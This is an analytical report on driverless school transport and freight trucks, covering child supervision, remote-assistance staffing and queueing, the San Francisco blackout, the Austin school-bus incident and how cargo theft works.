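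The connection can also fail when passengers most need it. San Diego's transit agency opposed Waymo's expansion, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as a sign that Waymo's cars could shut down and block streets. The commission's staff later asked Waymo for more information about unaccompanied minors and about rider safety during disruptions. These subjects are related because a citywide failure can strand many passengers at once, and children would then compete with adults for the same support agents. The number of vehicles one agent can handle therefore matters a good deal.

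Identity checks can also turn away children who should be allowed to board. Suppose a face check like the one Education Next described for the concept pod Hannah wrongly rejected a pupil once in every 100 checks. A bus that carried 40 children twice a day would turn a child away about four times a week. An attendant would recognise the child and let them on, but with no attendant the child would be left at the roadside. The operator could make the check more lenient, but it would then let in more people who should not board. A card or a code would avoid collecting face data, but children lose cards and lend them to friends.

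Following the trip by phone is cheap and reassuring for parents, and it may be how anyone first learns that a car has stopped in the wrong place. But a parent may be in a meeting or at work an hour away, and can usually only call someone. Waymo lets teenagers decide whether to share their trips, which respects a 17-year-old's wish for privacy but also lets a 13-year-old hide a trip from a parent. A school service could require sharing for younger pupils and relax the requirement as they get older.

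### Shorter rides or an adult in the car

The best argument for accepting these imperfect substitutes is that some children also fare badly under the present system. *Driverless Vehicles Should Replace the School Bus* (Miller and Riggs, 2026) opens with Madison County, North Carolina, where in 2023 the earliest high school pupil boarded at 4:51 a.m. and reached school at 8:04. That was an extreme case, but the average ride for the county's middle and high school pupils was 75 minutes each way. In Edenton-Chowan, another North Carolina district, the average morning ride was 32 minutes.

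Miller and Riggs attribute the difference largely to a shortage of drivers. Experts already plan the state's bus routes with sophisticated software, so better routing would not help much. North Carolina districts reported 1,278 bus driver vacancies in September 2026. In a national survey of school transport administrators that February, 75 percent named hiring and keeping drivers as a top challenge, and 11 percent named inefficient routing and scheduling. If vehicles did not need drivers, a district could run more of them, each with fewer stops.

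That conclusion depends heavily on whether every vehicle needs an adult on board. Suppose a district replaces one bus for 40 pupils with ten cars that carry four each. If every car needs an attendant, the district has to find ten adults instead of one, and the shortage gets worse. If the district kept the full-size bus and put an attendant on it, it would need the same number of adults as now, but they would be easier to recruit because an attendant does not need a commercial driving licence. Miller and Riggs put the cost of training for that licence at roughly $900 to $1,200 at a community college and $3,000 to $4,000 at a private centre. The large time savings come only if many children can travel with no adult in the vehicle.

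Mahanta (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles Aren't Built for Student Transportation*, argues that automated vehicles cannot carry children with no adult on board, at least for now. Mahanta is the chief legal and corporate affairs officer of HopSkipDrive, which sells school rides with human drivers. Mahanta writes that engineers use "edge case" for a rare situation they can solve later, but that in school transport such exceptions "happen every Tuesday morning". The examples include a forgotten backpack, a child who feels sick, a change of plan at the school gate, a passenger having a meltdown and an unfamiliar adult walking up to the vehicle.

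Mahanta is surely right that these things are common, but they may not all require an adult in the car. A remote agent could send the car back for the backpack or phone the parent about the change of plan. If a stranger approached, the doors could stay locked and the car could leave, which might be safer than relying on a driver who has got out to help. The sick child and the meltdown are harder to handle remotely, because an eight-year-old who vomits needs someone to clean up and judge whether it is serious, and a child who is hitting another passenger may have to be held back. Mahanta gives no figures for how often such incidents occur, although HopSkipDrive could presumably get them from its trip records.

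HopSkipDrive's drivers do not watch children full time because they have to look at the road. A remote team also monitors the rides. The driver is the one vetted adult in the car and can pull over and help. For a young child in distress, that is much better than having nobody there, but it is less than the full attention that "supervision" suggests.

Mahanta overstates two points. The claim that most states forbid minors to ride in automated vehicles without an adult is hard to reconcile with Waymo's teen accounts, which the company sells openly in four states. Mahanta also writes that a child without a phone has no way to communicate if the car stops unexpectedly, but a car can have its own screen and speaker. HopSkipDrive has a stake in how regulators settle these questions, and it became a party to California's robotaxi rulemaking in July 2026, according to Mason (2026), in *E-mail Ruling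 Granting HopSkipDrive Motion for Party Status*.

Both sides agree that there is a shortage of drivers. In HopSkipDrive's 2025 survey, for which Mahanta gives no sample size, 81 percent of school administrators were still struggling to find them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which children to consider first. Miller and Riggs's essay opens with a high school pupil, while Mahanta opens with an eight-year-old, and HopSkipDrive also carries children in foster care, homeless children and children with special needs. Mahanta distinguishes a teenager's Saturday ride to the cinema from the school run. The teenager is equally capable on both trips, but the school district arranges the school run, is responsible for it, and has to serve every pupil, including those whose parents would never have booked a robotaxi.

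### What parents have said and done

Parents could partly settle whether children ride without an adult by refusing to use such a service, but the evidence on whether they would is poor. *Youngstown City School District*, a student essay from D3 at Harvard, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 39 percent of parents were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless school buses. The essay gives no sample size. Parents who are enthusiastic about the technology's development may also be unwilling to put their own seven-year-old on the bus, and the question as reported does not distinguish a bus with an attendant from one without.

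Mike Petrilli predicted in 2014 that schools would inevitably buy driverless buses and that parents would demand an adult on board, perhaps a teacher's aide who could give lessons on the way, according to Education Next's *On Top of the News*. A useful survey of parents would describe one route and vary only the supervision, from an attendant to a remote adult to cameras alone. It would report results by the child's age, because the parent of a 16-year-old and the parent of a kindergartner are considering different services. It would also mention how long the current ride is, because a parent in Madison County might accept less supervision if it meant their child didn't have to start before 5 a.m.

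Parents' actual behavior is better evidence, though only about some parents. In San Francisco, some have sent middle school pupils alone in Waymos despite the company's age limit, according to a newspaper report that Mahanta cites. Demand therefore exists even where the company forbids the practice. But these families chose the ride themselves and presumably judged that their own child could manage it, so their behavior doesn't indicate how many families would accept an unaccompanied ride if the district assigned one to every pupil.

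### Small vehicles and the age of the child

Small vehicles solve some of the problems that make supervision necessary. A child riding alone cannot fight with anyone or be bullied. A pod that stops at the kerb outside each house can also spare children from crossing the road. According to Schlosser, Teague, the design firm behind Hannah, claims this benefit for its concept. The gain could be large, given the pedestrian deaths around school buses. Shorter trips also leave less time for anything to go wrong.

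The case for having no adult on board is weaker when two or more children ride together. Hannah would carry up to six, and a bully who shares a pod with one victim has no older pupils nearby to object. A district could separate children who do not get along more easily with ten small vehicles than with one bus, but only if it knows about the trouble. Siblings or friends might need little supervision, while two strangers of very different ages might need more than they would on a crowded bus.

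Illness, unfastened seat belts and smoke are still problems when a child rides alone, and some are worse. If a child collapses on a bus, other pupils shout, but a child alone in a pod has only whoever is watching the camera. If the pod fills with smoke, the child must undo the belt, open the door and stay out of traffic, perhaps with instructions over a speaker. Small vehicles therefore remove most of the work of supervising a group, but they make children who cannot look after themselves more dependent on outside help.

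Age limits are a rough guide to which children can ride without an adult. California's 2020 decision set the limit at 18. Waymo started at 14 and now allows 13-year-olds. Its sign-up rules also block the Google accounts of children under 13, which suggests that the age limit may be based as much on the rules for online accounts as on any study of what 13-year-olds can do in a stopped car. Neither California's limit nor Waymo's is based on published tests of children in driverless vehicles.

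A better limit would depend on whether the child can fasten and open a belt, describe a problem, follow spoken instructions under stress, get out on the safe side and wait there. Most healthy teenagers can probably do all of this, and many already cross cities alone by public bus, but most five-year-olds cannot do it reliably. A typical child could probably start riding alone in a small vehicle, with a remote adult on call, somewhere between the ages of about eight and 13. A pupil who has seizures or uses a wheelchair may always need an adult on board.

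Researchers could narrow that range without putting anyone on a road. They could seat children aged six to 14 in a parked vehicle, alone and in pairs, have a remote adult tell them to get out, and record how long they took and how many went to the wrong side. The same test with the intercom not working would show how many knew what to do without being told.

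## Remote staff who oversee several vehicles

A remote adult costs less than an attendant only if one person can cover several vehicles. Robotaxi and driverless truck companies already have their remote staff do this, although those staff mostly answer questions about driving. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they organise the work. Their replies give an unusually detailed public account of it.

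### One request for help

The vehicle usually starts the exchange with remote staff. Aurora (2026) told the senator that a truck sends a request for help when it meets something like an unusual road closure. Motional's letter describes a robotaxi that stops at odd traffic controls at a pick-up point and sends a remote agent the details and a plan for getting past them. The problems change as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but now account for about 6 percent.

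What remote agents can see and hear varies by company. Zoox's staff see and hear what the robotaxi's sensors pick up, and they can also see the system's planned next move. Motional's agents get only the outside cameras and sensors, with no picture or sound from the cabin, so they could guide a car around a burst water main without knowing that two passengers were fighting in the back.

The agent then answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked lane. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises or authorises the vehicle while it continues to drive itself. The automated driving system checks each suggestion against what its sensors detect and can reject it. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

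Waymo's remote agents answer a car's question within "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they spend reading it. Meanwhile, the car keeps working on the problem and, according to the company, usually solves it before the agent replies. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it should do something safe on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's and Nuro's vehicles come to a safe stop if they lose the connection altogether. This guards against a crash but doesn't address illness or theft.

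### When the remote person can drive

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the vehicle over a data link. Among the seven companies, only Tesla described this as part of its service. As a last resort, its remote staff can take over a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so nobody has to travel to move it. This seems to happen on real roads, as *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in recent crash reports to NHTSA. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, the company had never used it outside training.

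*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the replies. The table below combines the report's figures for data-link delay with details from the letters.

| Company | One-way delay | Can remote staff drive? | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No | 12 hours, day or night |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst | No | 7 hours 45 minutes |
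| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | No | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours at the desk |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | Only the 2 mph tool | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | No | Not given |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is plausible because a vehicle at 30 mph covers 13 feet in that time. But the office concedes that nobody has established how long a delay has to be to make remote assistance dangerous. If an agent needs several seconds to read and answer a question, an extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines hardly matters. The wait for a free agent matters much more, and none of the seven letters includes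 a figure for the longest waits.

The report's criticism of the companies' secrecy is stronger. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles send requests for help. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how many remote staff a fleet needs or how close the existing staff are to being overwhelmed.

### How many vehicles one person can cover

In February, Waymo (2026) reported that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo would need about one agent on staff for every ten cars. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress, a website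 that promotes good news about technology.

A company can support many vehicles with few remote staff if each vehicle needs help only occasionally and briefly. Suppose 100 vehicles each need help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent 1.5 minutes. The fleet would make 50 requests an hour, creating 75 minutes of work, or enough for 1.25 agents working without a pause.

Two people could do that work, but requests come in clumps. Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to estimate how often a caller finds everyone busy. It assumes that callers ring independently of each other, that some calls take longer than others, and that nobody hangs up. If A is the average number of people the work keeps busy, the formula for a team of three is:

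chance of waiting = W ÷ (1 + A + A²/2 + W), where W = (A³/6) × 3/(3 − A)

With A at 1.25, W comes to about 0.56 and the chance of waiting to about 16 percent.

| Staff on duty | Chance that a vehicle waits | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 16% | 51 seconds |
| 4 | 4% | 33 seconds |

Larger fleets need fewer people per vehicle, because busy spells in some places coincide with quiet ones elsewhere. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles with the same need for help per vehicle would require 17 staff, instead of 30, to keep the chance that a vehicle has to wait at about 17 percent.

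All of this depends on the vehicles calling independently. If something made 60 of the 100 vehicles call at once, each of the three agents would have 20 requests to handle, and the last vehicle would wait 30 minutes for an answer. In the larger fleet, if 600 vehicles called at once, the last would wait 54 minutes. The larger team would take longer because it has less spare capacity, which is also why it is more efficient on an ordinary day.

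These numbers also get much worse if remote staff look after people. Suppose 100 school buses made 50 calls an hour, but each call took 15 minutes because the remote adult had to calm a child or stay on the line until an ambulance came. The calls would keep 12.5 people busy, and the district would need 17 on duty to hold the chance of waiting at 17 percent. That is one remote adult for every six buses, close to the present national ratio of monitors to drivers. Children who had to wait would do so for more than three minutes on average, unless staff could pick out the urgent calls. Nobody has published how often children on a driverless bus would need help, so the number of staff needed could be far lower or higher, but the ratio of one agent for 43 robotaxis is a poor guide to it.

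Children also travel to and from school at the same times of day, so all of a district's buses would need oversight at once, for example at 7:30 a.m. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can use the same remote staff to cover a quiet evening in Phoenix and a busy one in Atlanta.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out almost a third of San Francisco, and many robotaxis needed help at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came in faster than agents could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to traffic jams.

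In a fuller account to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that signals began to fail at about noon and that requests did not rise far above their usual level until about 5 p.m. The company suspended its service at 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 percent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

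The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure cannot be right if only 829 were in the area, and it probably counts stops rather than cars. The two accounts agree on how many cars someone had to retrieve. The authority counted at least 63, which is just under 4 percent of 1,593.

The hypothetical queue helps explain what went wrong. If 500 cars had each asked for help once, all at the same time, a team of 70 taking 1.5 minutes per request would have cleared the backlog in about 12 minutes. But a car that crosses one dark junction soon reaches another and may ask again. If 100 cars each asked every ten minutes, handling their requests would take 15 people. With a team of three, the queue would keep growing until the cars stopped asking or left the road. Waymo's suspension of the service reduced the number of cars on the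 road and therefore the number of requests.

Waymo has not said how long the cars waited for answers, and its representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic. The longest published wait was on Waymo's hotline for first responders, which city emergency staff called 31 times. One of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A problem with traffic lights had caused a surge in requests from the cars, and at a hearing in March, Waymo said this surge had also slowed answers on the hotline.

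Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, since the software decides when a car asks for help. Waymo's remedies mostly address the cars' requests. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a district as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would prompt different requests, and Waymo did not tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity to answer them.

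A robotaxi may stay stuck even when a remote agent responds promptly. Photographs from that night show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have needed to move them in a particular order. Stanford CIS pointed out that this is difficult when agents help each car separately.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo has asked the commission not to set a standard for how quickly support staff must reach a passenger, or even require companies to report the time. It says there is no sign of unreasonable waits and that required times would limit its flexibility as it grows. Having no standard or reported times might be acceptable for adults who can get out and walk. But a school district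 should not put young children on a driverless bus without knowing how long they would wait for an answer, both on an average day and on the worst day of the year.

### When the human gives the wrong answer

Remote staff can also answer quickly but wrongly. On 12 January 2026, at about 7.55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

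These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). No one was in the car, and the remote agent was in Novi, Michigan. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It may find fault with the question the agent was asked, the picture the agent saw or the agent's training.

Nobody was hurt, and human drivers also passed the bus. Of the six vehicles that passed it, only Waymo's had stopped first. Still, the incident weakens the companies' assurance that their systems will reject dangerous advice, because the car behaved correctly until it received the agent's answer. It could check whether the road ahead was clear, but it had contacted the agent because its software could not determine what the bus's signals meant.

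Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The first question reflects its concern about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of the company's remote agents and hold local licences. The agent in this case worked in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against the overseas staff. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation because the bus's stop arms were out both before the car sent its question and after the agent answered.

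Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update to fix its problem with school buses, after Austin's school district reported that several Waymo cars had passed stopped buses. Investigators later opened an inquiry into another case, from 25 March 2026, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### Attention over a long shift

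A person who watches a screen for rare events tends to miss more of them as time goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in experiments prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

Waymo's arrangement avoids some of this problem. Its agents draw requests from a shared pool instead of watching particular cars, and they deal with each request in seconds. But an agent who has just answered a question about roadworks in Phoenix has to make sense of a street in Austin immediately, without having seen what happened there a minute earlier. Someone in the car would have seen the bus pull up. Waymo also assesses agents on both speed and accuracy, which could encourage haste, although nothing published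 suggests that it did in January.

Remote supervision of children or cargo would be more like watching Mackworth's dial for rare signals. The supervisor gets no request when a child is quietly struggling to breathe or a thief is stealing cargo. Either a person has to watch the video, or software has to detect the problem and call a person, who is then back to answering questions.

The companies manage fatigue differently. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, in addition to lunch. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, take breaks away from the desk, and can report fatigue without penalty. None of the letters includes error rates by hour of the shift, though the companies could presumably calculate them, since they log every session. Those rates would show whether specialists are still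 reliable late in a 12-hour night shift.

### The staff who go to the vehicle

When remote advice fails, someone has to travel to the vehicle. Motional sends field staff if it cannot solve a problem remotely. Waymo has a senior team in the United States that deals with collisions, talks to the police and passengers, and arranges towing. Remote staff can at least begin the response. After a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

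During the San Francisco power cut, emergency crews had to move at least two Waymo cars themselves. SFCTA reports that the company's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation where the blackout began. City officials told Waymo that moving its vehicles was not their responsibility, and Waymo's representatives agreed that first responders should concentrate on emergencies.

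The letters do not give a response time for field staff, meaning the time from an alarm to the arrival of someone able to intervene. In a city, that time depends on traffic, which is likely to be worst when many vehicles are stuck. On a long highway, distance alone makes the response slow. A technician who leaves at once still needs about an hour to reach a truck stranded 60 miles away. Anyone a company might send to protect the load would face the same delay.

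A company can shorten the wait for a technician by carrying one in the truck. Aurora now sometimes does this, but for more than a year it had people in its cabs for a different reason. It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, with an observer in the back seat on some trips. Within weeks the truck maker Paccar asked for a person in the driver's seat because its vehicles contained certain prototype parts. *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025), a blog post by Aurora's chief executive, explains that the company agreed although it considered the change unnecessary for safety. The observer moved to the front but did not drive, and the automated system remained responsible for pulling over if something went wrong.

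Aurora told Overdrive that the observers held commercial driving licences, but that the federal limits on driving time did not apply to them because they were not driving (*Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*). The same reasoning would presumably apply to a guard, who could then legally stay with a load for longer than a lone driver may drive in one stretch, but would still need sleep.

Aurora dropped the observer in July 2026 with its second generation of trucks, which it built on tractors from another manufacturer, International. A roadside assistance specialist may still ride in the back on longer routes, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*. Aurora says "this person is not there to drive or to supervise the driving", Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Paccar's chief executive said that summer that the company still had no plans to remove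 the driver on public roads, according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now*. Its trucks do run with empty cabs on private oilfield roads, using Kodiak's system.

Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles therefore provide little evidence of how thieves would treat a truck with no one in it. The company had driven only about 6,000 of those miles when it moved the observer to the front seat, and for most of the rest, anyone who looked into the cab would presumably have seen a person behind the wheel.

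## How freight is stolen, and whether a driver prevents it

Most people who steal freight in the United States never meet the driver. They take goods from an unattended trailer, or persuade warehouse staff to hand over a load that belongs to someone else. A driver can prevent only thefts that happen nearby, so the effect of removing drivers depends heavily on how thieves work.

### Four kinds of theft

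Hijackers use force or threats to take a truck or its load in transit. Thieves who want to avoid people steal parked trucks, trailers or everything inside them. Pilferage is the theft of only part of a load, usually from an unattended trailer. *The Fight Against Cargo Theft* (Short and Murray, 2025), a study by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), notes that carriers sometimes discover pilferage only at delivery, far from where it happened. Thieves also use deception, which the trade calls strategic theft. They pose as a legitimate carrier or broker, or alter the paperwork, so that the shipper gives them the load.

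Sources define the types of freight theft differently. *Statement of Donna Lemm* (Lemm, 2025), testimony to the US Senate for the American Trucking Associations, counts tricking a driver into pulling over as hijacking, even if nobody makes a threat. Its category of "straight theft" combines hijacking, burglary and pilferage, so a statistic for straight theft does not measure how often thieves use force.

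### Two American counts

Most of the American figures come from two companies, both of which sell anti-theft services. CargoNet, owned by the data company Verisk, pools reports from carriers, brokers and police in the United States and Canada. It recorded 2,072 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, a quarter fewer than a year earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). Estimated losses still rose by 39 percent to $718.9 million, almost as much as the nearly $725 million that Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) gives for all of 2025. Thieves are choosing more valuable loads. In the third quarter, 19 thefts involved goods worth at least $1 million, up from nine a year earlier, and many of those loads were electronics or data centre materials.

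CargoNet's published total for losses in 2025 may be too high. It almost exactly equals the number of confirmed thefts (2,646) multiplied by the average value ($273,990), so the company seems to assume that thefts with no recorded value cost as much on average as the others. That would overstate the total if victims are more likely to document expensive losses.

But many thefts never reach the database. More than two-thirds of the thefts that trucking companies suffer involve goods worth less than $50,000, often too little for an insurance claim, according to FreightWaves' *Fear of high premiums keeps cargo theft underreported*. The average loss in 2023 was $29,108 in ATRI's survey and $116,397 in CargoNet's data, a gap one would expect if small thefts go unreported.

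Estimates of the true cost therefore vary widely. ATRI puts it at about $6.6 billion a year, according to Transport Topics' *Cargo Theft Costs Trucking, Logistics Firms $18M Daily*. The survey behind that study covered 555 thefts and just over $16 million in losses, according to Overdrive's *Prime time for cargo theft* (2025), so the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on how well the surveyed carriers represent the industry. Lemm cites an insurance industry estimate of $15 billion to $35 billion.

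The security company Overhaul counts freight thefts in the United States by type. For 2025, the table shows the shares of three types, which together account for 80 percent of thefts (FreightWaves, *California, Texas account for 58% of US cargo theft in 2025*, 2026; Land Line, 2026). For the first quarter of 2026, it shows a fuller split (CCJ, *Deceptive pickups drive new wave of cargo crime*, 2026).

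| Type in Overhaul's count | 2025 (2,576 thefts) | January–March 2026 (574 thefts) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilferage | 43% | 37% |
| Full truckload | 27% | 24% |
| From a warehouse or other facility | Not given | 22% |
| Deceptive pickup | 10% | 10% |
| From a delivery courier | Not given | 5% |

These figures don't list hijacking separately. The categories for early 2026 add up to 98 percent, so hijackings must be either in the remaining 2 percent or counted in the other categories, most likely full truckloads. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures how many American truckers thieves threatened last year.

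CargoNet finds much more theft by deception. Fictitious pickups, in which thieves collect a load under a false identity, made up 25 percent of the incidents it recorded in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). Short and Murray report that fraud grew from 2.2 percent of thefts in CargoNet's data in 2018 to 25 percent in 2023.

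The two companies disagree about the number of thefts as well as the type. For the third quarter of 2026, CargoNet recorded 43 incidents in Texas. Overhaul placed 24.3 percent of its 629 thefts there, or about 153, according to Insurance Journal's *Despite Slight Drop in Q3, Cargo Theft Triples at Truck Stops* (2026). Each company evidently records only some of the thefts, and probably different ones. Small changes in either company's figures are therefore weak evidence of a trend, but both sets show that thieves take most stolen freight without confronting anyone on the road.

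### Where hijacking is common

A 2025 report by the freight insurer TT Club and the consultancy BSI lists the nine countries with the most cargo thefts, according to The Loadstar's *Your tracking system is now a weapon*. They include Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, which have a reputation for violent truck robbery, as well as the United States, Germany and India. The list is a poor guide to violence because it ranks countries by number of incidents, and a large country with a lot of freight and good records will rank high even if its roads are fairly safe. The article doesn't give the share of thefts that involved force, or the losses in Brazil, Mexico and South Africa.

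Official statistics in Brazil, Mexico and South Africa take account of force. Brazilian law distinguishes *roubo*, taking by violence or threat, from *furto*, ordinary theft. Mexico's federal crime figures separate truck robberies with violence from those without, and South Africa's police publish truck hijacking as a separate category. These counts rest on crimes reported to the police, whereas CargoNet and Overhaul collect reports from the industry, so comparing one country's total with another's would not be meaningful. To compare the danger to drivers, researchers would need the number of violent thefts per million truck miles, counted the same way in each country.

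Whether thieves hijack trucks or break into parked trailers matters for automation, because a hijacker uses the driver. A threatened driver will stop, unlock the doors and, if told to, drive the truck somewhere quiet. Where hijacking is the usual method, removing the driver protects a person and takes away the thieves' easiest way of moving the load, but it has neither effect where most thieves break into parked trailers.

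### What drivers do about thieves

Security advice gives drivers a modest role. *Crime suspicion or incident*, a chapter of guidance for truckers from the Cross-border Research Association, tells a driver who notices a theft to stay in the cab, lock the doors, start the engine, switch on the lights and sound the horn. It also tells the driver to call the police and the office, and to press the panic button if that is safe. It advises drivers who suspect a hijacking to try to keep the truck moving. Under the guidance, drivers should avoid provoking thieves and fight only if they cannot escape or if a life is in danger. Afterwards they should write down what they remember, because their testimony may help the police.

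An automated truck could do most of this. It can lock its doors, sound its horn, flash its lights, call for help and record faces and number plates with its cameras. A human mainly adds judgement, such as realising that the car alongside is behaving oddly, or that the man waving from the roadside is not really in trouble, and deciding to drive on. A driver who left the cab might scare off a thief, but the guidance says not to, and protecting a load does not justify risking the driver's life.

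This also limits how well a driver can prevent pilferage from a parked trailer. The driver may be asleep 50 feet from the rear doors. Truck stops and fuel stations accounted for 20.7 percent of Overhaul's thefts in the third quarter of 2026, and 82 percent of those were pilferage. That is about 107 thefts in three months with the driver probably on site. Insurance Journal reports that the share of thefts at truck stops nearly tripled from 7.3 percent, but the share for all of 2025 was 17 percent, so the 7.3 percent figure may have been unusually low.

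Those 107 thefts show that a driver's presence often fails to prevent theft, but not how many thieves saw someone in a cab and moved on. Carriers could estimate this deterrent effect from their own records by comparing thefts per thousand hours parked for trailers with a driver in the cab and for unattended trailers, at the same sites and with similar loads. If the rates were close, the deterrent effect would be small.

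Drivers often take part in theft by deception without knowing it. In one common fraud, criminals pose as a broker and hire an honest trucking company, whose driver unknowingly delivers the goods to the wrong address. In another, which Lemm describes, the real driver discovers the theft too late to prevent it, arriving at the warehouse after an impostor has left with the shipment.

Drivers can also take part in thefts. FleetOwner's *How cargo theft is changing in 2026* (2026) describes gangs that place a member as a driver with a legitimate trucking company. When the driver is given a load worth stealing, he parks and walks away, and the others take it. The company may fire him for leaving the truck, but it believes the theft was an ordinary one, and he finds another job. Some thefts recorded as straight theft must therefore involve deception. TT Club and BSI classify 22 percent of cargo thefts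 worldwide as inside jobs, presumably including those involving warehouse and office workers as well as drivers.

The table sums up what the driver contributes to each type. The entries are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured any of them.

| Type of theft | How a driver can help | How a driver can fail or make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Sees trouble early and keeps moving | Gives up the truck under threat, or drives it for the thieves |
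| Theft of a parked truck or trailer | Chooses a safe place to stop; raises the alarm | Is asleep or away; may be working with the thieves |
| Pilferage | Checks the seal; hears someone at the doors | Notices only at the next stop or not at all |
| Theft by deception | Questions a strange address or changed paperwork | Follows false instructions in good faith |

### Taking the driver out

*Is automation the answer to insurers’ nightmares?*, a 2019 article by the law firm Kennedys, sets out arguments on both sides. The main argument in favour of automation is that cargo is most vulnerable when a truck stops for a long rest, which driverless trucks do not need. US rules generally let a truck driver drive for 11 hours before taking ten hours off. A 1,000-mile trip at an average of 60 mph takes nearly 17 hours of driving, so a lone driver must park for at least ten hours along the way. A driverless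 truck could cover the distance with brief stops for fuel and inspection.

Ending drivers' rest stops would not prevent most cargo theft, however. In Overhaul's figures for early 2026, truck stops and fuel stations accounted for 10 percent of thefts and unsecured parking for 12 percent. Even if all of those thefts happened while drivers were resting, ending the rests would prevent only about a fifth of the total. Warehouses accounted for 41 percent, and goods will be stored there whether or not trucks have drivers. Driverless operation could even add some waiting if automated trucks run only between depots beside the highway, because trailers would stand there until a local driver collected them.

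If the cab is empty, thieves also have no driver to threaten or bribe, and they cannot plant one of their own. Short and Murray list danger to drivers, especially in hijackings, among the harms of cargo theft, and a company that uses no drivers avoids that danger entirely. Gangs that rely on a driver to walk away from the truck would have to corrupt someone else, perhaps a depot worker or a member of the remote staff. One dishonest person in a control room might be able to affect many more trucks than one dishonest driver could.

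Automation might make some kinds of deception harder, because a thief couldn't pose as the driver of a driverless truck and a warehouse could check a fleet's trucks electronically. But a carrier-vetting executive told FleetOwner that the weakest point is the pickup, where staff turnover is high and training is limited. As long as the warehouse also loads trucks with human drivers, an impostor can arrive in one of those. Verisk expects fraudsters to focus more on misdirecting loads that shippers have given to legitimate carriers. A driver who knows the customer might question a sudden change of address, but an automated truck would go wherever the dispatch system sent it unless someone had built in a check.

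Kennedys' main worry is that thieves could easily stop an automated truck. If the truck brakes for any obstacle, they only have to block its way, while a human driver might recognise the trap and drive around it. The article also warns that a truck whose safe response to a cyber attack is to pull over could leave its load exposed. This is the same problem with the minimal risk condition, that the safest place to stop for traffic may be a bad place to leave cargo. It is also unclear who would pay for the loss. The 1956 international convention on road haulage excuses a carrier for circumstances it could not avoid, and a court might ask whether a human driver would have avoided them.

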